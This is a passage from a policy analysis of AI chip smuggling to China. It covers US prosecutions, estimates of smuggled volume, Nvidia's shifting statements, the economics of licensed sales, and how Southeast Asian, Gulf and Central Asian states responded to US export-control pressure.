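In October 2026, prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server reseller near Los Angeles. According to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), goods worth more than $300 million allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) adds that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million in ten months. Shipping companies are normally paid to move goods and have little use for AI servers, so these payments should have looked strange. In one transaction, the owner ordered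 27 servers for about $7.6 million and sent them to Kuala Lumpur. An associate later told a Malaysian official that they had gone to a buyer in China.

Sellers stopped one scheme before any chips left. The US Department of Justice alleges that three people used the names of Thai companies to order 750 servers, 600 of which contained restricted chips, for about $170 million in October 2023. The Daily Signal reports that the purchase appeared to have failed by February 2024, and that Nvidia and Supermicro had alerted investigators.

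In a much smaller case, the US Department of Justice charged four people in Florida in November 2025 over conduct that allegedly ran from September 2023 until that month. Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China*, whose headline wrongly calls two of the defendants American, puts the total at $3.89 million. The group allegedly shipped 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips and tried to ship 50 H200s.

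| Case | Alleged conduct | Value | Countries on the route | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, August 2025 | October 2022 – July 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Singapore, Malaysia | Charged |
| Houston, December 2025 | October 2024 – May 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempts | False third-country buyers; goods went to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; two others charged |
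| Supermicro employees, March 2026 | 2024–2025 | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million diverted | Taiwan, Southeast Asia | Charged |
| Thai order, March 2026 | May 2023 – February 2024 | $170 million, not delivered | Thailand | Charged |
| Earthmade, October 2026 | 2023–2024 | More than $300 million | Malaysia, Singapore | Charged |

### What late charges do to deterrence

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds companies that looked legitimate and transit points in Southeast Asia across the prosecutions it reviews. Most of the cases also involved false information about who would use the goods. One would expect these weaknesses in a system that relies on exporters to report the destination and user.

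Charges usually came long after the chips had shipped. Earthmade received the last listed payment in October 2024, two years before the arrest. The Los Angeles exports allegedly began almost three years before anyone was charged, and even in the Supermicro case, charges came ten months after the spring 2025 shipments. Part of the delay comes from building a case rather than discovering the crime. The Thai order had collapsed by February 2024, after the sellers became suspicious, but prosecutors did not announce charges until March 2026.

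Delay changes the reseller's calculation. In the earlier example, a reseller who got caught lost both the chip and the markup. If the authorities come for her only after the buyer has paid, she keeps both gains and risks just the penalty, so her expected profit on each chip is

m − c − pF = 15,000 − 3,000 − 60,000p.

The trade now pays until the chance of punishment reaches 20%, compared with 11.4% when the authorities catch the goods on the way.

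People who live in the United States, though, face a much heavier penalty than $60,000 a chip, because conspiracy to violate the export control law carries up to 20 years in prison. American prosecutions should therefore strongly deter a California company owner but barely deter a broker in a country that won't extradite him. One of the three defendants in the Supermicro case was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

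A late conviction also leaves the chips in China. By the time of the Earthmade arrest, an H100 delivered in 2023 could have run for about three years, through several generations of AI models. If the control is meant to deny China computing power, stopping one shipment at the warehouse does more than convicting its seller afterwards.

### How many chips get through

The values in these cases can't simply be added, because some include attempts and the $2.5 billion is a total for purchases. If all the allegations are true, the schemes that delivered anything moved $1 billion to $3 billion worth of goods over about three years. The lower figure includes only $510 million from the Supermicro case, and the higher one assumes that all $2.5 billion went to China. Earthmade's 27 servers cost about $281,000 each, or $35,000 per chip if each server held eight. At that price, $1 billion to $3 billion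 would be roughly 29,000 to 86,000 chips.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide mostly because so little of the smuggling can be observed. At $35,000 a chip, the median estimate for that one year would be worth $4.9 billion, more than all the prosecuted cases combined.

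The indictments do make the bottom of the CNAS range look doubtful. Ten thousand chips would cost about $350 million. Earthmade alone received $176 million from the Malaysian shipping companies in 2024. If the company in the Supermicro case made only a tenth of its purchases that year and sent them to China, the two schemes together would already pass $350 million. (Some of Earthmade's servers held gaming cards, which are cheaper, so its share of the money would have bought more cards but less computing per card.)

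The best-known figure for 2025 is a Financial Times estimate, cited in *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), an engineering paper on ways to locate chips. It puts the value of Nvidia chips that reached restricted destinations in the three months to July at $1 billion. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew about the deals. This method only counts sales that left a trace journalists could find, so it probably misses many others. The three months also overlap with the roughly three weeks in which the Supermicro defendants allegedly diverted $510 million. If one supply line could move that much so quickly, $1 billion for the whole trade over three months seems rather low.

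More recently, Ferreira (2026) reported on an investigation that put sales of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips to China in the billions of dollars.

How much smuggling matters to China depends on the chips' computing power as well as their number. By IDC's figures, Chinese customers received 2.2 million Nvidia AI chips in 2025, a 55% share, which implies a total of about 4 million from all suppliers. If smuggling had continued at $1 billion a quarter, it would have brought in about 100,000 B200s at $40,000 each, or 2.5% of that total. But a B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100, while the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs only about 15% as many as an H100.

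The next table converts everything to H100 equivalents, assuming that Nvidia's recorded shipments were all H20s and that every Chinese chip matched the average Epoch AI expects for Huawei's chips in 2026.

| Source of chips in 2025 | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled B200s, at $1 billion a quarter | 100,000 | 230,000 |
| Nvidia's recorded shipments | 2.2 million | 330,000 |
| Huawei | 800,000 | 470,000 |
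| Other suppliers | 1 million | 590,000 |

On these assumptions, smuggled chips provided about 14% of the computing power that China added in 2025. If the $1 billion was the whole year's trade, the share would be 4%. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 would equal about 9% of the same 2025 supply if the chips were all H100s. It would be a larger share of the 2024 supply, because Chinese factories made fewer chips that year.

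These percentages could easily be wrong by a factor of two. IDC may have counted some smuggled chips among Nvidia's shipments, and Chinese chips in 2025 were probably weaker than the 2026 average. The calculation also leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Still, it shows why a count of chips is misleading, since smuggling could supply one chip in forty but one seventh of the computing power.

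The share can be small nationally and still large for one company. Suppose one company obtained all 25,000 B200s that $1 billion would buy. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would take about 51 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training above which the AI Diffusion Rule controlled a model's weights. A country's average computing supply is therefore a poor guide to whether its best-equipped company can train an advanced model.

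### What Nvidia has said

*The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) shows how far Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has changed his account of chip diversion. In May 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He pointed out that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes, and said that buyers monitored themselves carefully.

The argument about weight was poor, because the smugglers in these cases used freight companies, which move heavy machinery every day. Weight is a good reason to doubt only that people carry such systems in suitcases. Huang also spoke around the time that, according to prosecutors, $510 million worth of servers was on its way to China. He may well not have known, since the alleged scheme depended on deceiving the manufacturer and evidence of it became public only ten months later.

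The remarks mattered because Nvidia was seeking licences for China at the time. After the Supermicro charges, senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked the commerce secretary to investigate whether Huang had misled the officials who granted those licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). An official who believes no chips leak through third countries has one less reason to refuse a direct sale or attach strict conditions to it.

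Nvidia's position shifted between March and June 2026. In March it responded to the Thai case by saying that its due diligence "works well", as CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports. In June, Huang told shareholders that data centers built from smuggled chips were unworkable, according to Stan (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*. Buyers seem to have expected the machines to run, since somebody in China wired more than $50 million to the Houston scheme.

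On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, and he blamed a supply chain with many tiers (Cirrone 2026, *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*). His written testimony describes him as Nvidia's chief executive, so the resignation reported in November had apparently not taken effect. Warren accused him of lying repeatedly to justify chip sales to China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter.

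In his written testimony, the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang says he now recognises that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He lists new measures, including a chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and software to help detect diverted chips. He also says he believes Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

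This claim is much narrower than the one he made in 2025. It concerns what Nvidia believes about its customers, and a seller that asks few questions can sincerely believe that almost any customer is legitimate. Caro argues that Nvidia's business never required it to know where its chips ended up. In its 2025 financial year, the company attributed $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, to customers billed in Singapore, but shipments there made up less than 2% of revenue. At least $21 billion worth of goods therefore went outside Singapore.

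Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices, which large companies often do for ordinary reasons, so the $21 billion should not be read as an estimate of smuggling. But the figure does show how much lawful trade already involves chips that are somewhere other than the buyer's address, and a false end user is harder to notice among so many legitimate ones.

### Whether licensed sales displace smuggling

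Huang's critics and supporters disagree about whether the United States should sell China more chips legally. One argument for legal sales is that they would put smugglers out of business. The effect on smuggling probably depends on which chip is sold and what the buyer wants it for.

Suppose an H20 costs $12,000, an H200 $30,000 and a B200 $40,000. A buyer will pay a smuggler's markup on a B200 only if the total price is no more than the cost of getting the same performance from legal chips.

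| Legal chip | Cost of matching a B200's 16-bit speed | Highest markup for speed | Cost of matching its memory bandwidth | Highest markup for bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $182,000 | $142,000 | $24,000 | None |
| H200 | $68,000 | $28,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |

For training, where speed matters most, the H20 offers smugglers almost no competition. Huawei's best chip already limits the markup to around $95,000, as the earlier comparison with the B300 showed, and the H20 costs more for the same speed. A plentiful supply of H200s would lower that limit to $28,000. At that markup, smuggling B200s becomes unprofitable once the chance of loss passes about 20%, compared with 47% when Huawei's chip sets the limit. For inference, which often depends on bandwidth, two H20s can do the work of one B200 for less than a B200 costs in the United States.

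Legal H200 sales should also eliminate most of the markup on smuggled H200s. Smugglers' remaining customers would be buyers who cannot pass the screening or do not want to try, such as companies that supply the Chinese military. The volume of smuggling might fall a great deal while the sales that most worry US officials continue.

The H20 provides a weak test of this reasoning. Commerce began to license it in August 2025, and smuggling continued, as one would expect if buyers wanted faster chips for training. The alleged conduct in the Florida case lasted until that November and included attempts to ship H200s, and reports of large-scale sales continued through 2026. Nobody has comparable volumes for the months before and after licensing began, so it is unclear whether smugglers lost some inference customers to the H20. The Financial Times estimate comes from a period when the government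 had stopped H20 sales, so a comparison would require a matching figure for a later quarter.

The H200 would be a better test, but according to Feith, none of the licensed chips had arrived as of April 2026. Licences can't lower the price of smuggled chips if no licensed chips are delivered. They might even raise demand for smuggled chips, if companies had planned their data centers around H200s that did not arrive.

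Black-market prices would show better than court cases whether legal H200s displace smuggled ones. If they do, the markup on the H200 should collapse within a few months of the first large deliveries, while the markup on the B200 falls more modestly. If neither markup changes, the smugglers' customers probably could not have bought legally.

Legal sales also make investigators' work harder. As long as the United States licensed no H200s for China, any H200 in a Chinese data center was evidence that somebody had broken the law. Once legal ones arrive, an inspector or an informant has to establish where each chip came from. Allowing sales also makes the government's position look inconsistent. CyberScoop noted that prosecutors announced Hsu's guilty plea while the administration was considering looser rules, and that investigators had called the H100 and H200 some of the most sensitive technologies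 under US control. A month later, BIS opened the H200 to case-by-case licensing.

### Why more cases may not mean more smuggling

Six prosecutions in fifteen months could as easily reflect better policing as a surge in smuggling, since the number of cases depends on both the number of crimes and the share that investigators discover. If smugglers make 1,000 deals and prosecutors charge 3 of them, a rise to 6 cases could mean that smuggling has doubled or that investigators have become twice as effective. Cases could rise even if smuggling fell, provided detection improved enough.

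The alleged conduct began in 2022 in one case, in 2023 in three and in 2024 in two. None of the cases involves conduct that began in 2025 or 2026. Many of the charges came two or three years after the first shipment, so recent schemes would not yet have reached the courts, and the lack of later cases does not show that the trade has stopped. Counts for those years will keep rising for some time, whatever smugglers are doing now.

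If better policing explains the increase in prosecutions, the delay between shipment and charge should shorten, and prosecutors should catch more schemes while the goods are still in a warehouse. More prosecutions with the same delays would suggest a larger trade, or at least more staff working through old cases. The evidence of greater enforcement effort is mixed. Prosecutors have become busier, but Feith noted that BIS was adding few companies to the Entity List.

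The cases are also a skewed sample of smugglers. Most of the defendants lived or worked in the United States, bought goods there and left records that an American court could obtain. A broker in Southeast Asia who buys Taiwanese-made servers from a local distributor may never appear in an American indictment, even though the Foreign Direct Product Rule covers his goods. US counts also leave out prosecutions by other governments, such as Singapore's. So these cases don't show that most smuggled chips start out in California or Texas.

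Nvidia's use of the Thai case has a similar flaw. The company was right that its checks stopped that order, but it has nothing to report when an order passes them. Across the six cases, the Thai order was about $170 million of some $3 billion in actual or attempted trade, or roughly 5% by value. That share isn't Nvidia's success rate, because many blocked orders never lead to a prosecution and many that get through never come to light. Measuring the success rate would require randomly sampling the orders that sellers approved for the region and finding out where the servers are.

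## How intermediary states have chosen between tolerance and enforcement

Brokers who buy servers in Singapore or Malaysia and resell them to China are mostly out of reach of American courts, so their own governments largely decide whether they stay in business. Those governments have made different choices, and they differ in what the trade earns them, what they could lose by protecting it, and whether the United States threatened them or offered them something.

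### Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

Singapore enforces United Nations sanctions and multilateral export controls. It does not consider itself obliged to enforce another country's unilateral controls, though its ministers tell companies with foreign business to take them into account. In February 2025 its prosecutors nevertheless charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use their servers. The servers, which the law minister valued at about $390 million, had gone on to Malaysia and probably contained Nvidia chips.

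Charging fraud allowed Singapore to act without recognising American export law, because lying to a seller for gain is a crime there whatever the goods are. But if a supplier never asks about the end user, a dealer can send servers to China without lying, which leaves no fraud to prosecute.

The prosecution put little of Singapore's economy at risk, since most of Nvidia's sales there were only invoices for goods that went elsewhere, and invoicing creates few jobs. Singapore had much to lose by not prosecuting, because its banks, port and technology companies all depend on foreigners' trust.

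Malaysia earns far more. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts data center investment there at nearly $100 billion since 2021. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 and says some projects depend on demand from Chinese companies. One such customer may have been Alibaba. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, the state next to Singapore.

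In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, tranship or send through the country any high-performance AI chip of American origin. Companies had to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. The ministry used a catch-all clause in Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, so violations were an offence under Malaysian law that customs officers could enforce. A week earlier, President Trump had threatened Malaysia with a 25% tariff, and the press had reported that Washington was drafting chip restrictions for Malaysia and Thailand.

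The permit applied to chips leaving Malaysia but not to chips that stay there and serve Chinese customers over a network. A re-exported server earns somebody a commission, whereas a data center brings the country construction work, electricity sales and tax revenue for years. So the government gave up little income by restricting re-exports and kept the more valuable data center business. The earlier inequality misses this difference because it uses a single figure, T, for all transit income. A state can enforce strictly on one route and leniently on another, and both choices can serve the same interest.

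Malaysia has also tried to keep Chinese suppliers available. In May 2025, a deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei's Ascend chips, and the government distanced itself from the announcement almost immediately. In the terms of Clayton and colleagues' model, Huawei is Malaysia's fallback, and a better fallback limits what Washington can demand. But publicizing that fallback may be unwise while the country's largest investors still want Nvidia chips.

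Taiwan differs in having its own reasons to keep chips from China, which it regards as a military threat. In June 2025, it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to the list of companies that Taiwanese exporters need a permit to supply, and in 2026 it moved towards its own chip export controls. Servers in the Supermicro case allegedly passed through Taiwan on the way to Southeast Asia. A domestic control would let Taiwanese prosecutors treat such a shipment as a breach of Taiwanese law without having to prove fraud.

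### Access in return for conditions in the Gulf

Since October 2023, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Saudi Arabia, while most buyers in Singapore and Malaysia could buy the chips without one until November 2026, so the Gulf governments were bargaining for access they did not yet have.

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies. Under American pressure it agreed to remove the equipment and sell the investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft put $1.5 billion into it. In May 2025, the American and UAE governments announced a giant data center campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

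The first approval was much smaller. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42 had prepared for such terms with a set of rules for securing the chips and screening their users, which it calls the Regulated Technology Environment.

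Approving chips in instalments gives the United States leverage over the buyer. Suppose, using invented figures except for the first, that a company has received 35,000 chips and could secretly sell 5,000 of them to China at a markup of $15,000 each, a gain of $75 million. If the authorities find out, it gets no more chips. Each later delivery is the same size, and each chip in it is worth $10,000 more to the company than it costs, so a delivery is worth $350 million. If only one more delivery is due, cheating is profitable unless the chance of discovery exceeds about 21%. If five are due, that threshold falls to about 4%. The leverage shrinks as fewer deliveries remain, so a seller who wants compliance should always have something left to deliver.

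Withholding a delivery is also easier than carrying out a threat. To punish a trading partner, the United States has to impose a measure that hurts its own companies and starts a diplomatic quarrel. If it doesn't approve the next licence, American sellers still lose money, but no official has to announce a punishment. A Gulf government should therefore take the risk of losing future chips more seriously than a Southeast Asian government took the risk of American retaliation before 2026.

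A further difference is how clearly each arrangement rewards good behaviour. The earlier inequality compared the gains from tolerating the trade with qL, the expected loss from American punishment. This assumes that a state which enforces is safe. If Washington may punish it anyway, then only the difference matters, and the state gains by tolerating the trade if

T + V + E > (q₁ − q₂)L,

where q₁ is the chance of punishment if it tolerates the trade and q₂ is the chance if it enforces. With the figures from the earlier example, the difference has to be at least two percentage points before enforcement pays. If the United States is 10% likely to punish a tolerant state and 9% likely to punish a cooperative one, the state should tolerate the trade, even though both risks are large. A written agreement with audits can make the difference wide. A vague warning leaves it small, however frightening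 the punishment.

The demand that G42 give up Huawei equipment also fits the model of Clayton and colleagues. It removed a security risk and made G42's fallback worse, so the United States can ask for more next time.

Members of Congress from both parties objected in 2025 that the Gulf agreements would put large amounts of computing power in states with close ties to China, under untested guarantees. The offer also becomes less effective once the chips have arrived, because the United States cannot take them back. A promise not to re-export the chips does not limit who can rent them.

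Another criticism is that a deal whose terms depend on the White House can reward investment or political friendship as easily as good controls. Bjorn Beam, a consultant quoted in C-Level Folha's *Compra de supercomputador de IA por Lula dependerá de aval* (2026), expects Washington to approve a Brazilian government supercomputer but to demand concessions for it. He notes that the president has the last word when the departments reviewing a licence disagree. If states come to believe that favours matter more than enforcement, the gap between q₁ and q₂ closes again.

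The United States has also tried to make such cooperation collective. In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that promise to work together on the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centers. Singapore was among the first to sign its non-binding declaration, and the UAE joined in January 2026. Eleven months after signing, Singapore was on the list of countries that need licences, so membership by itself gave it little protection. The UAE was not on that list, but only because exporters there already needed licences under the older rule.

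### Russia's neighbours and Türkiye

The states around Russia faced mostly threats from the West. None of them joined the Western sanctions, and all earned a good deal from trade with Russia after 2022. They responded to Western pressure by restricting only a narrow set of goods.

Türkiye, a NATO member that buys large amounts of Russian gas and oil, stopped the transit of sanctioned Western goods through its customs territory in March 2023. It later blocked exports to Russia of American-made items in 46 categories that Western governments considered most useful for weapons. Turkish companies could still sell Russia most other goods. This lowered q while giving up little trade, because the US government cared far more about microchips than about washing machines.

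Kazakhstan had less freedom to choose because Russia could punish it as well. The two countries share a customs union and a very long border, and most of Kazakhstan's oil reaches the sea through a pipeline across Russian territory. In April 2023, Kazakhstan introduced an online system for tracking goods that cross its borders. That October, a deputy trade minister said the country had banned the export of 106 products to Russia, including drones and electronic components. His ministry then denied that there was any special ban on trade with Russia and said it was applying ordinary controls on dual-use goods. The restrictions may have been much the same under either description, but the second was less likely to antagonize Russia.

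Kyrgyzstan promised closer checks but did less than the other two. The extra transit trade was very large relative to its economy, many Kyrgyz families live on wages earned in Russia, and the country exports too little to the West for a Western import ban to be much of a threat. Western governments instead sanctioned individual Kyrgyz companies and banks, and President Sadyr Japarov complained publicly about the pressure.

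In June 2023, the European Union's eleventh sanctions package added Article 12f to its main regulation on trade with Russia. The article lets member states ban exports of chosen sanctioned goods to a third country if there is a continuing and particularly high risk that the goods will go on to Russia. They can impose a ban only by unanimous agreement, and only after diplomacy and narrower measures have failed.

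In February 2026, the European Commission proposed using the tool for the first time, to ban exports of computer-controlled machine tools and radio equipment to Kyrgyzstan. The member states adopted the ban that spring in the twentieth sanctions package, nearly three years after they created the tool. By then, traders had had plenty of time to profit and find other routes.

The EU also began with one of the smallest intermediaries, the opposite of what Elsayyad and Konrad advise for tax havens. This is understandable, because EU exporters lose very little in Kyrgyzstan and would lose a great deal in Türkiye or China. But the EU's greater potential losses in larger countries are also a reason to expect the trade to move to one of Kyrgyzstan's larger neighbours.

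### How the five countries answered the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It also warns of import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule.

No government on the list announced that it would resist. Singapore's was the most concerned about its reputation. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes its ministries as telling the press that they "do not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to break foreign laws. The ministries also said they were studying the new U.S. chip export controls "carefully" (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*). Josephine Teo, the digital development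 minister, said that Singapore and the United States had agreed to keep in touch about the Megaspeed and Supermicro investigations (AsiaOne, 2026, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*). She wants "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*), which sounds like a request for Gulf-style terms.

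A week later Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further, saying that Singapore and the United States were setting up a mechanism to help enforce American chip controls (The Star, *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, 2026). Singapore's earlier policy did not require this. The country has not abandoned that policy entirely, since its investigation of Megaspeed still concerns possible breaches of its own laws.

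Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data center operators should comply. In Shenzhen, he also asked Washington to clarify its licensing requirements and the rules on services to third parties, which Malaysia took no action against in 2025 (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). His ministry planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once it was officially informed of the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). A deputy minister told parliament that customs and enforcement agencies would help look for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

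Lenders had reacted before any of this. Three days before BIS issued the rule, bankers were saying that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centers had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Banks that expect a data center to lose its chip supply will not wait for the government to decide how to respond. This supports the view that a hegemon can often do more by threatening companies that need future supplies than by threatening their government.

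Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country was prepared and would look more closely at data centers. "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment of these goods," she told CNBC, in an interview that Ang quotes.

Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and "seeking industry input" on its effects. On 27 November, its digital minister, Meutya Hafid, announced that the government had prepared three measures in response, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). Four days later, the United States said it was ready to set up secure AI export cooperation with Indonesia, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026).

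Brazil's government at first said only that it was assessing the impact of the American chip restrictions, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The science ministry did not comment to C-Level Folha, but unnamed officials there and in the foreign ministry were annoyed and said it made no sense to treat a government as a suspected smuggler. Brazil wants to spend R$959 million on a supercomputer, and its tender in effect limits the suppliers to Nvidia and AMD, so it now needs an American licence. BIS will consider how effective Brazil's export controls are and how well Brazil cooperates with American enforcement. Alcides Peron, a professor of international relations, expects that Brazil will also have to explain its contract with Huawei, which includes an offer to transfer technology. He doubts that Brazil could easily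 find another partner willing to do so.

The first problem for private buyers in Brazil is delay. C-Level Folha's *Restrição dos EUA a exportação de chips de IA entra em vigor* (2026) reports that BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025. In a small CSIS survey, more than half of the American companies said their average wait was over 180 days. If a chip stays competitive for about three years, a 62-day wait uses up 6% of that time and a 180-day wait uses up 16%. The Brazilian software industry association complains that the exemption for American-owned buyers gives them an unfair advantage over local firms.

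### How far the cases fit the models

| State | What it earned | What it could lose | Pressure or offer | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Mostly invoicing | Its reputation and its chip supply | American investigations; a licence requirement in 2026 | Charged three men with fraud; agreed to work on joint enforcement |
| Malaysia | Large data center investment, partly for Chinese customers | That investment | Tariff threat in 2025; a licence requirement in 2026 | Required permits for re-exports; told operators to follow the US rule |
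| Taiwan | Chip and server manufacturing | American support, and its own security | American requests | Restricted sales to Huawei and SMIC; moved towards its own chip controls |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Little so far | Future deliveries of chips | Licences with conditions | Accepted security and reporting terms |
| Türkiye | Trade with Russia and Russian energy | Western markets and banking | Western warnings | Stopped transit; blocked a short list of goods |
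| Kazakhstan | Transit trade | Western trade, or Russian goodwill | Western warnings | Tracked goods; controlled dual-use items |
| Kyrgyzstan | Transit trade that was huge for its economy | Little trade with the West | Sanctions on companies; an EU export ban | Promised checks |

The inequality fits these cases reasonably well. Singapore gave up little by prosecuting, while Kyrgyzstan, which had the most to gain for its size and the least to lose, enforced least. Taiwan's case supports the suggestion that a state's own interest in keeping goods from the target should be part of the calculation. Early's finding that allies enjoy political cover fits Türkiye, which traded heavily with Russia without facing the EU's export ban.

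Indonesia fits this pattern less well. Earlier in 2026, its officials had raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. Ang reports that they found unused server racks without the expensive processors, which suggests that the chips had never been installed there. BIS listed Indonesia anyway, as it did Singapore after the fraud charges and Malaysia after the permit requirement. An official in a country not yet listed could conclude that q₂ is almost as high as q₁, and that cooperation mainly produces evidence against their own country.

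On a more favourable reading, BIS may have judged these countries by the chips that got through rather than by their effort, and more effective enforcement would have spared them. The rule also gives them a better reason to enforce from now on. BIS reviews applications case by case and counts cooperation in a country's favour, so each licence can serve as a smaller version of the offer the Gulf states received. The approach to Indonesia suggests that Washington sees licences this way. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so a government that wants better terms may have to satisfy them as well as BIS.

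Eight states are too few to separate these explanations. Nobody has measured V for Kazakhstan or q for Malaysia, so one can pick values that make almost any decision look rational. The pressures also overlap. Malaysia introduced its permit while it was negotiating over tariffs and expecting a chip rule, so we can't tell from its decision which of them mattered. The sample is also skewed, because a country that quietly turned smugglers away from the start never became a known transit hub. Most of the evidence comes from government announcements, and little can be inferred from them about how many servers customs officers stopped.

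Changes within a single country are more informative, since its geography and alliances stay the same. In 2025 Malaysia restricted re-exports but not rental to Chinese customers, which is consistent with what each was worth. The November rule puts the rental income at risk for the first time. If the inequality is right, Malaysia should now start policing its data centers' customers under its own law, and more strictly the more licences depend on it. If Malaysia only passes Washington's requirements on to the 117 projects while Chinese companies keep renting through new intermediaries, either the threatened loss is too small or Malaysian officials do not believe that enforcement would prevent it.

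## Where legal rules attach and what they leave open

Every jurisdictional control depends on some fact about a transaction, such as where the chip is, who owns the buyer, whose technology went into the product, what the buyer does with it or which market it affects. A company avoids the control by changing that fact while keeping the benefit of the deal, so how much it loses by making the change is a fair measure of how well the control will resist avoidance. Controls based on where chips are located are therefore easier to avoid than controls based on the market affected, because a Chinese laboratory loses almost nothing by moving its computing from Shenzhen to Johor, whereas an AI company that gives up its European customers loses their revenue.

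### Where the chip is

Customs officers can check where an item is more easily than who owns it or what it is for, so most export controls start with location. But a customer can rent a chip without being near it. In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls therefore did not stop data centers from serving customers in countries to which shipping the chips would have required a licence.

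Chinese organisations used this freedom quite openly. In August 2024, Reuters reported, citing Chinese tender documents, that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. That November, the same newspaper traced 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 2,304 chips in total, to a data center in Jakarta. An Indonesian telecoms company had bought them for INF Tech, a Shanghai company, to use.

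On the facts reported, all three rentals appear to have been lawful. They differ greatly in size, which matters for any rule that sets a threshold. They are only the cases that journalists found, so they are weak evidence of how much computing Chinese companies rented in total.

### Who owns the customer

Ownership is harder to change than location, because someone has to give up shares or control. Since November 2023, BIS has used ownership to extend the chip controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

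That requirement came into doubt when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had absorbed it. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) maintains that the requirement had stayed in force throughout. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) calls the episode a potential loophole that the Commerce Department created. Both descriptions could be right, since a requirement can be in force while exporters have good reason to think it has lapsed.

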